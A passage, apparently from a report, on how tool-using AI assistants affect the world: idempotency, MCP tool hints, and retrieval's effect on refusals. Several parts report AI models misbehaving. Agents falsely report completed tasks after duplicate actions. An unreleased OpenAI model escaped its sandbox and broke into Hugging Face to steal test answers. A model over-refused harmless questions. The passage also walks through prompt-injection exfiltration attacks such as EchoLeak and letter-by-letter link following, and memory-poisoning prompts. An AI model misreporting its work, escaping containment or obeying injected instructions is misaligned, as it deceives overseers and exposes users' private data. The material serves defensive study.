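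| Web search tool | The model | The model's search terms, which go to a search company | Nothing | There is no change to undo, but the shop cannot recall the search terms |
| Database lookup tool | The model, within limits that the host program sets | An order number, which goes to the shop's database | Nothing | There is no change to undo |
| `create_refund` | The model proposes the order and amount; the host program adds the payment reference and the key | The payment details, which go to the payment company | The customer receives money | Not reliably; the customer may have to agree to pay again |

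Only the operation in the last row is meant to have an external effect. The operations in the first three rows differ in who writes the request and who receives it, which matters for privacy.

### Safe and idempotent requests

Web engineers classified requests by their effects long before language models used tools. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, defines two properties of request methods, which are verbs such as GET and POST that specify the kind of request being sent to a web server. A method is *safe* if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client (the program making the request) neither requests nor expects any change on the server. A method is *idempotent* if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one.

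If $s$ is the state of the server and $f(s)$ is the state that the request is meant to produce, the two properties are

$$\text{safe: } f(s)=s\qquad\qquad\text{idempotent: } f(f(s))=f(s)$$

Every safe method is also idempotent, because repeating a request that changes nothing still changes nothing. But an idempotent method may not be safe. DELETE, for example, removes a record, and deleting it twice has the same result as deleting it once. GET is both safe and idempotent, and POST, which can create new records, is neither.

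Both definitions concern what the client asked for. A server may log every GET request, or charge an advertiser when someone clicks an advertisement, and the request still counts as safe because the client did not ask for those effects. A programmer can still break the rule, and Fielding gives the example of web addresses that end in `page?do=delete`. A search engine's crawler, which follows links with GET assuming it is harmless, could delete many pages this way. The standard requires the site's owner to block such actions when they are requested through a safe method, so a program that treats GET as safe depends on the owner having done this.

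Refunds show why idempotence can depend on the arguments as well as the function. Stripe allows several partial refunds on one payment until nothing remains, and then returns an error. If the host program accidentally sends the full $80 refund twice, the second request fails. If it sends a $30 refund for a broken lid twice, the customer receives $60. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, written for developers on that website-building platform, describes an optional parameter that prevents this by including the amount already refunded in each request. If the program sends a first $25 refund twice, both requests give that amount as $0. The second request fails because the shop has already refunded $25 by the time it arrives.

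Until 2026, HTTP had no method well suited to complicated searches. A GET request has to carry its search conditions in the web address, where they run into length limits and leak into access logs (InfoQ, 2026). Many developers used POST instead, so any software between client and server had to assume that the search might change something. *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) added a method for requests that carry content as POST does but are safe and idempotent. MCP's `tools/call` has the same ambiguity that POST had, because it carries both searches and refunds.

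### When nobody knows whether a call worked

Idempotence matters when a connection fails. Suppose the host program sends the $30 refund request and receives no answer. The payment company may never have received the request, may have paid but had its reply lost, or may still be processing the payment. The host program gets a timeout in all three cases. If it resends the request, the customer may get two refunds, and if it gives up, the customer may get none.

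Li tested how models handle this problem, using simulated services for billing, email, social media posts, support tickets, databases and software deployment. The experiments covered nine models and 25,930 runs. In most runs, Li told the models to carry out every action exactly once. A hidden ledger recorded what happened, so Li could count duplicates without relying on the agents' reports. The table shows how often six strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two weaker ones duplicated an action after each type of failure.

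| What went wrong | Six strong models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the reply never arrived | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action succeeded, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still on its way when the connection timed out | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

In the first two cases, an agent can usually look up whether the action has taken effect, and the strong models nearly always did so after a timeout. This check matters for a write tool because a call that appears to fail may still have worked. But when the request was still on its way, the strong models checked, found nothing and sent it again, and then the original arrived as well. In the last case no error appeared, so the agents had no reason to check, and strong and weak models did almost equally badly.

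Li also proved that checking cannot solve the delayed-request problem by itself. Imagine two situations that begin with the same timeout. In one, the request has vanished, and the only way to complete the task is to send it again. In the other, the original will arrive after a delay $\delta$. Until it arrives, every check gives the same result in both situations, so an agent that relies only on checks must behave the same way in both. Suppose the agent always completes the task within time $T$ when the request has vanished, and the service's records can be out of date by up to $\lambda$. Then, for an action that is not idempotent, the agent will produce a duplicate whenever

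$$\delta>T+\lambda$$

With $T$ at five minutes and $\lambda$ at two, an original that arrives after eight minutes always leads to a second refund.

Waiting longer before checking helps only if someone knows the maximum delay. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, a rule to wait two minutes led to exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule to wait an hour did so in only 84%, and the average task took about 50 minutes.

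The better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request and reuses whenever it repeats that request. The service carries out each key once and answers any repeat with the original result. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes one way for the host program to generate the key automatically, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) sets out:

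$$k=\text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time window})$$

A hash function always turns the same inputs into the same short code, so a retry in the same time window gets the same key. The choice of window is a compromise. A retry in the next window would get a new key and could result in a second payment, while two genuine $30 refunds on one order in the same window would share a key, and the service would carry out only one.

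When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, without software to do it for them. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key, and a few came from agents that changed the key when they retried, for instance by adding "-retry1" to it.

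After a failure, when a check could show whether the action had already happened, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation in duplication that Li's statistical analysis could explain. When a check could not show this, the tool's design accounted for 81%. The choice of host program made almost no difference in either case. Li triggered the failures deliberately, so these percentages do not show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, which is a reason to distrust an agent's own account.

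### Hints about what a tool does

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's developer declare the tool's effects in four optional fields. If a field is missing, the host program should assume a default value (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026).

| Hint | What it declares | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
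| `idempotentHint` | A program can safely repeat the call with the same arguments | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

A tool without hints is therefore interpreted in the most cautious way. A host program might run a read-only tool without asking the user, show a warning before running a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and treat the output of an open-world tool with suspicion.

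However, these are declarations by whoever runs the server that offers the tool, and they can be wrong. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every field a hint and leaving each host program to decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* tells programmers never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. For a firm guarantee, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

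Honest developers can also disagree about what a hint means. The maintainers contrast "destructive" changes with "additive" ones. A refund adds a transaction to a ledger and an email adds a message to an outbox, so a developer could reasonably mark both tools as non-destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, instead sort tools by consequence into pure (computing from the arguments alone), read, write and destructive, and they call a tool destructive if nobody can undo its effect. Refunds and emails are both destructive by this definition, because a refund moves money and an email reaches people who will read it.

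A hint can influence the host program without influencing the model. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that a model typically sees a tool's name, description and parameters, but often not its hints. They built a simulated office in which an assistant manages a calendar, a mailbox and a task list, and tested small open models of up to about four billion parameters. They instructed the models to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, but one model, Qwen3-4B, deleted something or sent a message without confirmation 94 times in the main test.

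Further training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on those tasks from 53% to 99% and taught it to handle the office tools safely. But the model asked for confirmation much less often when given the unfamiliar tools of an online shop. It had apparently learned to ask based on the tools' names instead of what they did. Adding the tools' effects to their descriptions during training improved confirmation on unfamiliar tools only slightly. These models are much smaller than the ones that checked before retrying in Li's experiments, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a model that is careful with one set of tools will be careful with another.

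### Read-only, write and the shift towards action

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* gives two broader classifications of tools. The US standards agency published it in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. The first classification sorts tools by purpose. *Perception* tools let a model observe something, such as a database or the results of an internet search. *Reasoning* tools, such as calculators and planning software, help it work something out. *Action* tools directly affect the environment, by running code, controlling a browser, making phone calls or moving a robotic arm.

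The second classification combines what a system may do with how far its developers can trust its environment. NIST gives one example for each combination.

| | Read-only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Use of a specific application through its interface | A coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted environment | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

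RAG and deep research, in which a system searches the web over many steps and writes a report, have the same permissions but differ in whose text they read. RAG is in the upper row on the assumption that the developer controls the collection it searches. Assistant B belongs there as long as it searches only the shop's own policy. If the shop added customer reviews to the collection, B would be reading text by strangers and would belong in the lower row with C, which searches the web.

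Assistants D and E both belong under constrained write, because the only thing either can change is the customer's refund. The table does not show that D needs an employee's approval and E does not. Participants in NIST's workshop listed autonomy as a different basis for classification, along with others such as whether an action is reversible and how easily people can monitor it.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, used the first classification in the March 2026 study of MCP tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, and 14 human experts agreed with it in 81% of the cases they checked. Half of the published tools were for perception and 36% for action. The share of usage that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies.

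The download counts behind these shares come from the two main public registries of JavaScript and Python packages. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 MCP servers to download figures. A server usually offers several tools, and the study counted one download as one use of every tool on it. If a developer installed a server that could read and edit files but only used it to read them, the download would still count towards action. The figures also leave out tools that companies run privately and many connectors built into chatbots. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

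Those developers are also a narrow group. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of server downloads, so the study is much better evidence about programming assistants than about shops. The share was 80% on Smithery, a registry that records uses instead of downloads.

Much of the growth in action tools came from general-purpose ones that control a web browser or a whole computer. A browser tool counts as an action tool because it can click and type, but an agent may use it only to read a page, so part of the growth could be reading. The study is therefore a more direct measure of growth in agents' ability to change things than of growth in the number of changes they make.

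Payment tools are a clearer case, since they exist to move money. The number of MCP servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That count covers published servers and doesn't measure how many payments agents made with them.

The institute's blog post about Stein's study gives the starting share for action tools as 24% instead of 27%, but the final share is the same, at 65%. Some other numbers also differ slightly, such as 46 payment servers in January 2025 instead of 47, so the post may use an earlier version of the data.

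## Can a system that only reads affect anything outside itself?

NIST lists both retrieval-augmented generation and deep research as read-only, a term that describes a tool's intended effect on the system it queries. A read-only system can still affect things outside itself, depending on who else learns of the query, what other software does with the answer, and where the answer ends up. Assistant B has almost no outside effect if the shop keeps its refund policy on its own server and shows the reply as plain text. The search then sends nothing to anyone else, and the reply matters only if the customer acts on it.

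### What a request reveals and what it can set off

To fetch a web page, a program has to send the site an address, which can contain much more than the page's location. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link that helps a user find a car but also reveals to the car-search service that the user lives in London. Websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so the information can outlast the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool*, publishers may keep whatever an address contained even when Anthropic retains no data.

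Search terms reveal information in the same way, but to a search company. Assistant C could search for the kettle's model number and the word "recall", which would reveal almost nothing. It could also paste in the customer's whole message, including a name and home address. The model writes the search terms, and making the tool read-only doesn't stop it from copying private text into them.

A request can reveal information even if it contains no private text. Microsoft (2025) describes a covert channel in which an attacker who can observe some effect of a tool call learns one bit from whether the call happens. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company is about to be sold.

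A request can also change something on the site that receives it, as with the `page?do=delete` addresses that Fielding warns about. *Safe interactions*, from the web standards consortium W3C, holds that a program takes on no obligation by retrieving a page. It says it is wrong to publish a link that charges a credit card or subscribes someone to a mailing list when a program follows it. Some site owners break this rule. If C opened a link labelled "check whether your kettle is affected", a badly built site might register the customer for a replacement. The request would still count as safe, even though it caused the registration, because C asked only for a page.

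### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

These leaks are more serious when an outsider can choose what leaves. The best-known account of when this can happen is by Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can steal data from a system that combines three things:

- access to private data;
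- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker might control;
- a way to communicate with the outside.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the untrusted content, and the model may follow them because it cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are. A tool meets Willison's third condition if it can make a web request, load an image or even just provide a link for the user to click, so an attacker can steal data without a write tool.

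The web search tool in C can supply both of the last two conditions, because its results bring strangers' pages into the context and its requests carry information out. How much an attacker could steal depends on what else is in the context. In the shop's original version, that is only the shop's instructions and whatever the customer has typed. If the shop adds a second read-only tool that looks up past orders, a fake recall notice for the kettle could contain instructions to look up the customer's order history and send it to the attacker. The two tools together can harm a customer in a way that neither could alone, even though neither changes a record.

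Search terms go to the search company, where an attacker normally cannot see them. To receive the data, the attacker needs C to open a page on a site the attacker controls, or to put a link to that site or an image from it in its reply. A search tool that returns stored excerpts is therefore safer than one that fetches pages live, provided the shop also controls what its chat window displays.

Willison's conditions concern data theft, and a system that doesn't meet them can still do harm in other ways. For example, a false recall notice could lead C to give bad safety advice even if C had no access to private data. Microsoft similarly distinguishes data theft, which is a risk for many kinds of application, from the unintended actions an attacker can cause, which depend on what the particular application can do.

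### EchoLeak

By June 2025, Willison could list more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of weakness. One of the best-documented cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's files and messages. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, showed that an outsider could extract confidential information by sending an employee one email. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), titled with the flaw's number in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

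Copilot could read the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, according to the discoverers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Most of this came from inside the organisation, but anyone could add text to the mailbox by sending an email.

The attacker's email looked like an ordinary business message, which helped it get past a Microsoft classifier meant to detect injected instructions. It also covered many workplace topics, so Copilot's search was likely to retrieve part of it when the employee later asked about one of them. The model then followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included confidential details.

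Copilot could not send emails on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in their case study, *EchoLeak*. The program that displayed the answer sent the data when it automatically tried to load the image, as browsers normally do, so the employee did not have to click anything. Two other safeguards should have prevented this. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing them. A rule let the page load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

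An attacker could have obtained anything in the model's context, including earlier messages in the chat, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and organisation. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately after building a working demonstration in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

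EchoLeak is strong evidence that a read-only system can cause harm. A reviewer who checked Copilot's tools for write access would have missed the problem, because the attack relied on retrieval, an answer and the software that displayed it. One email from a stranger was enough to make Copilot's collection untrusted, just as customer reviews would make B's untrusted.

Willison notes that companies usually fix such flaws by closing the route through which data leaves. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included stripping certain links and images from incoming external content. Closing a known route can work well, but the model can still follow instructions in what it reads, and researchers may find another route. In June 2026, The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search found by the security company Varonis. A single click on a link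 to a genuine Microsoft domain could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies the flaw, like EchoLeak, as command injection.

### Limits on which addresses a model can open

Developers considered the side effects of browsing well before these cases. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the live web. The model could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow links, scroll, find text on a page and quote passages as references. The researchers judged the risk from real-world side effects to be very low, because the model could interact with the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following links that already existed.

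Nakano and colleagues gave an example of what could go wrong without an attacker. If the model could fill in web forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. The human demonstrators it learned from might never do this, but if the model stumbled on the trick during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the training would probably reinforce it. They added that a capable enough system could escape such limits, though they thought WebGPT was far from being able to. They argued that developers should need stronger proof of safety before giving more capable models web access, even during training. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company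 that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers.

WebGPT had little private information to leak, since most of its questions came from a public Reddit forum. Assistants now often have access to a user's files and past conversations, so AI companies also restrict the addresses that a model can open.

Anthropic's documentation describes a fetch tool that opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, from the results of tools that the developer's own application runs, or from an earlier search or fetch. The model therefore cannot take an attacker's address, add the customer's name to the end and open the result. Because software outside the model enforces the rule, it holds even when the model has followed an attacker's instructions. Anthropic still warns of "residual risk" and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or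 with non-sensitive data. Developers can also limit the number of fetches or the domains the tool can reach.

In September, Willison (2025) pointed out that the rule was looser than one that allowed only addresses from the user. The following July, Willison (2026) described how the looser rule had let Ayush Paul get Claude's chat application to leak a user's name, home city and employer. Paul built a site whose pages contained links for different letters, and Claude spelled out the information by following them. The rule allowed this because each address had appeared on a page Claude had already fetched, so Claude didn't have to construct any.

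A little arithmetic shows why checking each address separately cannot prevent this. If every page offers $n$ links and the model follows $k$ of them in turn, the sequence can convey up to

$$k\log_2 n\ \text{bits}$$

With 26 links per page, four choices can distinguish $26^4=456{,}976$ messages, even if the site's owner wrote every address without putting anything private in it. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. It fixed this by preventing the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched, which also makes it harder for Claude to explore a legitimate website.

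OpenAI instead checks whether an address was already public. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts builds an index of addresses on the open web. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the software checks whether the address matches one in the index. If it doesn't, the model has to try another site or the user sees a warning. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets.

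OpenAI found that a list of trusted sites was insufficient, partly because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which can lead people to click through them without thinking. Any remaining warnings have the same weakness. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the company also applies its check to searches in Deep Research. If a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, the system either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request.

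The index protects only against private data in the address, and OpenAI says that a page that passes the check may still be misleading or contain harmful instructions. An attacker who got enough pages into the index could in principle still learn something from which of them the model opened, as Paul did. A program can also trigger a change by requesting a public address.

### Saved text that returns later

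An answer can also have an effect if it is stored. Many assistants now save facts and preferences from one conversation and add them to the context of later ones. NIST lists memory as a reasoning tool rather than an action tool, which makes sense from the model's side. But saving text is an external effect, because the text is kept outside the model and its context. The saved text can influence answers weeks later.

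Microsoft's security researchers found companies trying to exploit assistants' memory for advertising. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all real businesses, in 60 days of email traffic. They counted attempts, and success varied between assistants and over time, so the figures do not show how many memories changed.

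A personal memory mainly affects one user, but a shared collection can spread a mistake to many. Suppose the shop adds C's past replies to the collection that B searches. C once read on a forum that customers have 14 days to return a kettle, and repeated it in a reply. B might retrieve that reply and give the same wrong limit to other customers. B's answer would be well grounded in the retrieved text, and removing the forum post would not correct it.

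### When a person acts on the answer

Microsoft illustrates the danger of a manipulated memory with a hypothetical chief financial officer who asks an assistant to compare cloud computing companies. Weeks earlier, the officer clicked a button that planted a recommendation for one of them in the assistant's memory. The assistant strongly recommends that company, and the officer's firm signs a contract worth millions. The assistant's answer influenced how the firm spent its money, even though the assistant had no access to that money.

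Retrieval can make such influence stronger. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but they worried that its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. They feared that this would add to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In one example, WebGPT drew on an unreliable source to tell a questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

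It helps to separate these cases by what completes the effect and what the person involved can know at the time.

| Effect | What completes it | What the person can know |
|---|---|---|
| A search sends a customer's name to a search company | The host program | Usually nothing |
| An image request carries private data to an attacker | The software that displays the answer | Usually nothing |
| A link carries private data when a customer clicks it | The customer's click | Where the link seems to lead, but often not what it carries |
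| A firm signs a contract after a manipulated recommendation | The firm's decision | The recommendation, but not why the assistant made it |
| A customer throws away a kettle after reading the manufacturer's recall notice | The customer's decision | The advice and the evidence for it |

The first two effects are direct, because software completes them without a human decision. The others depend on a person's decision, and there is a reasonable case for not attributing them to the system. Books, road signs and search engines also influence what people do. If every such influence counted as an action by the system, the difference between C, which can only advise on a refund, and D, which can request one, would almost disappear.

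On the other hand, developers build assistants so that people will act on the answers, and can foresee that many will. A person's decision also explains less of the outcome when the person lacks the information needed to make it well. The customer who clicks a link without knowing that it contains private data has chosen only to visit a page. That case is closer to EchoLeak than to the case of the customer who reads the recall notice. The less the person could see, the more of the effect it seems sensible to attribute to the system and to whoever built or manipulated it.

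How much a system affects the world through its readers also depends on what they would have done without it. The finance officer might have chosen the same company anyway. Measuring the influence would require comparing the decisions of people who saw the answer with those of similar people who did not. Microsoft's example is hypothetical, so it offers no such comparison.

A model can also affect the world through its readers without retrieval. Assistant A, which does not search, could also persuade a customer to throw away a working kettle. Retrieval lets outsiders influence the answer after training has ended, and it gives readers sources that may make the answer more convincing. Often those sources also make the answer more accurate, in which case people are right to act on it.

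When a program acts on an answer, no reader judges the answer first. Suppose the shop adds a script that scans C's replies and issues a refund whenever one contains the words "your refund is approved". C's tools would still only run searches, but its text would move money without an employee's approval, just as E's function calls do.

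## Does retrieved text change how a model behaves as well as what it knows?

Retrieved text can change whether a model refuses a request, what it asks the user for and which tools it calls, as well as which facts appear in its answer. Attackers can exploit this. Researchers have also found that many models answer harmful questions more often even when given ordinary documents. Findings differ on how much of this increase comes from information in the documents and how much from a greater tendency to comply.

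### Facts and instructions in the same tokens

The refund policy that assistant B retrieves contains a fact (the 30-day limit) and an instruction (to require a photograph). The shop wants the assistant to use both, and both reach the model in the same sequence of tokens as the shop's own instructions and the customer's message.

When a program queries a database in SQL, it can send the command separately from the values a customer typed in, so the database never runs those values as commands. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no such separation. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label retrieved text as data and train models to prioritize the developers' instructions. This makes a model less likely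 to follow a stray instruction, but it relies on a learned tendency, not a rule that software enforces.

Vocabulary doesn't separate instructions from data either. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared published developer instructions with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also appeared in the messages, depending on the tokenizer. Some overlap is inevitable because people write both in ordinary language. A web page could also contain any of the remaining tokens.

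### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that hide instructions in material a model will read. They demonstrated these attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, and on applications they had built. They compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code. They also noted that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could generate the messages to the user or the search queries needed to achieve it.

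If the shop adds customer reviews to the collection, a stranger could write in one that assistants should approve every refund without requiring a photograph. That instruction has the same form as the shop's real rule. An assistant that ignored all instructions in retrieved text would not follow the one in the review, but it would also ignore the shop's rule.

The model makes the same mistake in each case, but the consequences depend on its tools. If B follows the review, the customer receives a false promise. If D follows it, it writes a refund call that an employee can still refuse. If E follows it, the refund goes through.

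Greshake and colleagues describe more serious combinations, such as an email assistant that can both read and send messages. It could pass the attacker's text on to other people, whose assistants might do the same, spreading the attack like a computer worm. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning a program that an outsider can induce to misuse its privileges. He says the worst case for a system that calls tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, though this doesn't indicate how often attacks succeed. EchoLeak showed that the worst case can be serious even when the tools are read-only.

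### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. If documents supplied only facts, a model that refused a harmful question should still refuse it after reading an encyclopedia article.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether retrieval changes how safely models answer, using eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, a search program found the five best-matching paragraphs in English Wikipedia, and a separate model judged whether the answer was safe. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with retrieval. The rate for Llama-3-8B, which refused nearly everything without retrieval, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

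Yet 94.7% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs were safe, in that they contained no harmful answer to the question. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time with a safe set and 31.5% of the time with an unsafe one. Weighting these rates by how common each kind of set was gives the overall figure:

$$0.947\times7.9\%+0.053\times31.5\%\approx7.5\%+1.7\%=9.2\%$$

An unsafe set of retrieved documents was four times as likely as a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer, but safe sets were so much more common that they accounted for about 82% of the unsafe answers. The researchers counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed that it was, so some useful but harmful details may have remained in the "safe" group.

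When An and colleagues read a sample of these cases, they found two patterns. Sometimes the model put a document's information to a different use, such as turning a document about the reasons for climate change denial and how to counter it into a misleading speech promoting denial. At other times, it added material from its own training, even though the prompt restricted it to the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources, but they did not test this directly.

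The effect was not universal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers only 0.7% of the time with safe documents, compared with 0.3% without any. Zephyr, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, gave unsafe answers in more than a third of cases with or without the documents. Gemma-7B seemed unaffected, but its apparent safety came partly from reading the documents poorly, since it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in them.

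### Is the presence of retrieved text enough?

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared five models on their own with agents that used the same models to search Wikipedia or the web. They tested three agents on four question sets, two about social bias and two about harmful requests. Refusal rates fell in all 60 comparisons. On one set of harmful requests, a Wikipedia agent lowered the rate from 96% to 85% for GPT-4o-mini and from 96% to 68% for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Adding safety instructions to the agents usually reversed part of the decline.

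Yu and colleagues also tested versions of the open models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing. The agents refused less often than these altered models on some of the bias questions, but on the harmful requests every agent refused more often than the altered version of its model. The researchers concluded that retrieval can weaken refusals as much as deliberate tampering does, which is too strong for the harmful requests.

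Most of the decline in safety appeared with a single retrieved document. Retrieving ten documents at a time over four rounds of search made little further difference, and a more accurate search did not make safety worse. Yu and colleagues therefore attributed the decline mainly to the presence of retrieved context. On 250 harmless prompts, retrieval had no significant effect on safety scores.

However, an agent differs from a plain model in more than its documents. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) lists what an agent's input typically adds to a chatbot's: a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and specifications of those tools. Yu and colleagues themselves suggest that instructions to "retrieve and answer" might override safety instructions. An and colleagues' simpler comparison has a milder form of the same problem. With a model $G$, documents $D$ and a question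 $q$, they compared

$$r_{\text{retrieval}}=G(i\oplus D\oplus q)\qquad\text{with}\qquad r_{\text{alone}}=G(i'\oplus q)$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The instruction changes from $i'$ to $i$ when the documents arrive, so the documents may not explain the whole difference.

Tests with irrelevant documents can show whether retrieved text makes a model less safe merely by being present. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests and scored the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a web page and 1.72 with an off-topic one. The off-topic pages covered other sensitive subjects, including illegal drugs and computer security, so even a page on a dangerous subject did not raise compliance unless it matched the request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that random documents led to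 the safest behaviour in all five models they tested. The mere presence of retrieved text is therefore unlikely to make models less safe. The text has to be relevant, which is also what makes retrieval useful.

### The same page, pasted or fetched

Nawal and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the effect of a page's content from the effect of how it reached the model. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and stored a copy of each page, so the text was identical however the model received it. No page contained an attacker's instructions.

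| What the model received | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A relevant page in the prompt | 2.47 |
| A relevant page fetched with a tool, before the harmful request | 2.44 |
| A relevant page fetched with a tool, in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| An off-topic page fetched with a tool, in response to the harmful request | 1.72 |

Placing the page in the prompt raised the average score by 0.67 points, and fetching it in response to the request added another 0.19. More than three quarters of the total rise therefore occurred without any tool. When the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request, the score was almost the same as when the page was in the prompt. The tool seems to matter mainly when the model uses it to start carrying out the harmful request.

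Nawal and colleagues call this "commitment bias", meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request after acting on it by fetching a page. They tested whether the separate fetch reduced refusals only because it added a turn to the conversation. An unrelated, harmless exchange produced about a third of the reduction, so the extra turn explains some of the effect but not most of it. The term describes a pattern in the model's answers, and the experiments don't show what inside the model causes it.

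Five of the eight models scored higher with the tool than with the page in the prompt. Qwen2.5-32B, Granite-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable difference, though Llama's result is hard to interpret because nearly half of its outputs with the tool were further tool calls instead of answers. The tool condition also came with extra instructions, including one to use the fetched page to answer the request, and these may account for some of the average difference of 0.19 points.

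There is separate evidence that the format of a harmful request affects whether a model refuses it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models from five families on harmful requests presented both as ordinary chat and as tasks for a tool. The models refused 44% to 76% of the chat requests but often failed to refuse the same requests in the tool format. Some of the apparent effect of retrieval on an agent's behavior may therefore come from tool use.

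### New information or a greater tendency to comply

To give a correct answer to a harmful question, a model has to comply and also have the information:

$$P(\text{correct harmful answer})=P(\text{comply})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{comply})$$

Suppose a model attempts 80% of such questions and 30% of its attempts are correct, so its overall success rate is 24%. If a document raises the share of attempts that are correct to 90%, the overall rate rises to 72%, even though the model attempts no more questions than before. A document could also make the model attempt more questions without changing what it knows.

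Indira Saravanan and Fraser built RAG-Safety-Bench to separate these possibilities. They used 346 harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and gave each model no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same subject that lacked the answer, or random harmless documents. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the specific harmful information.

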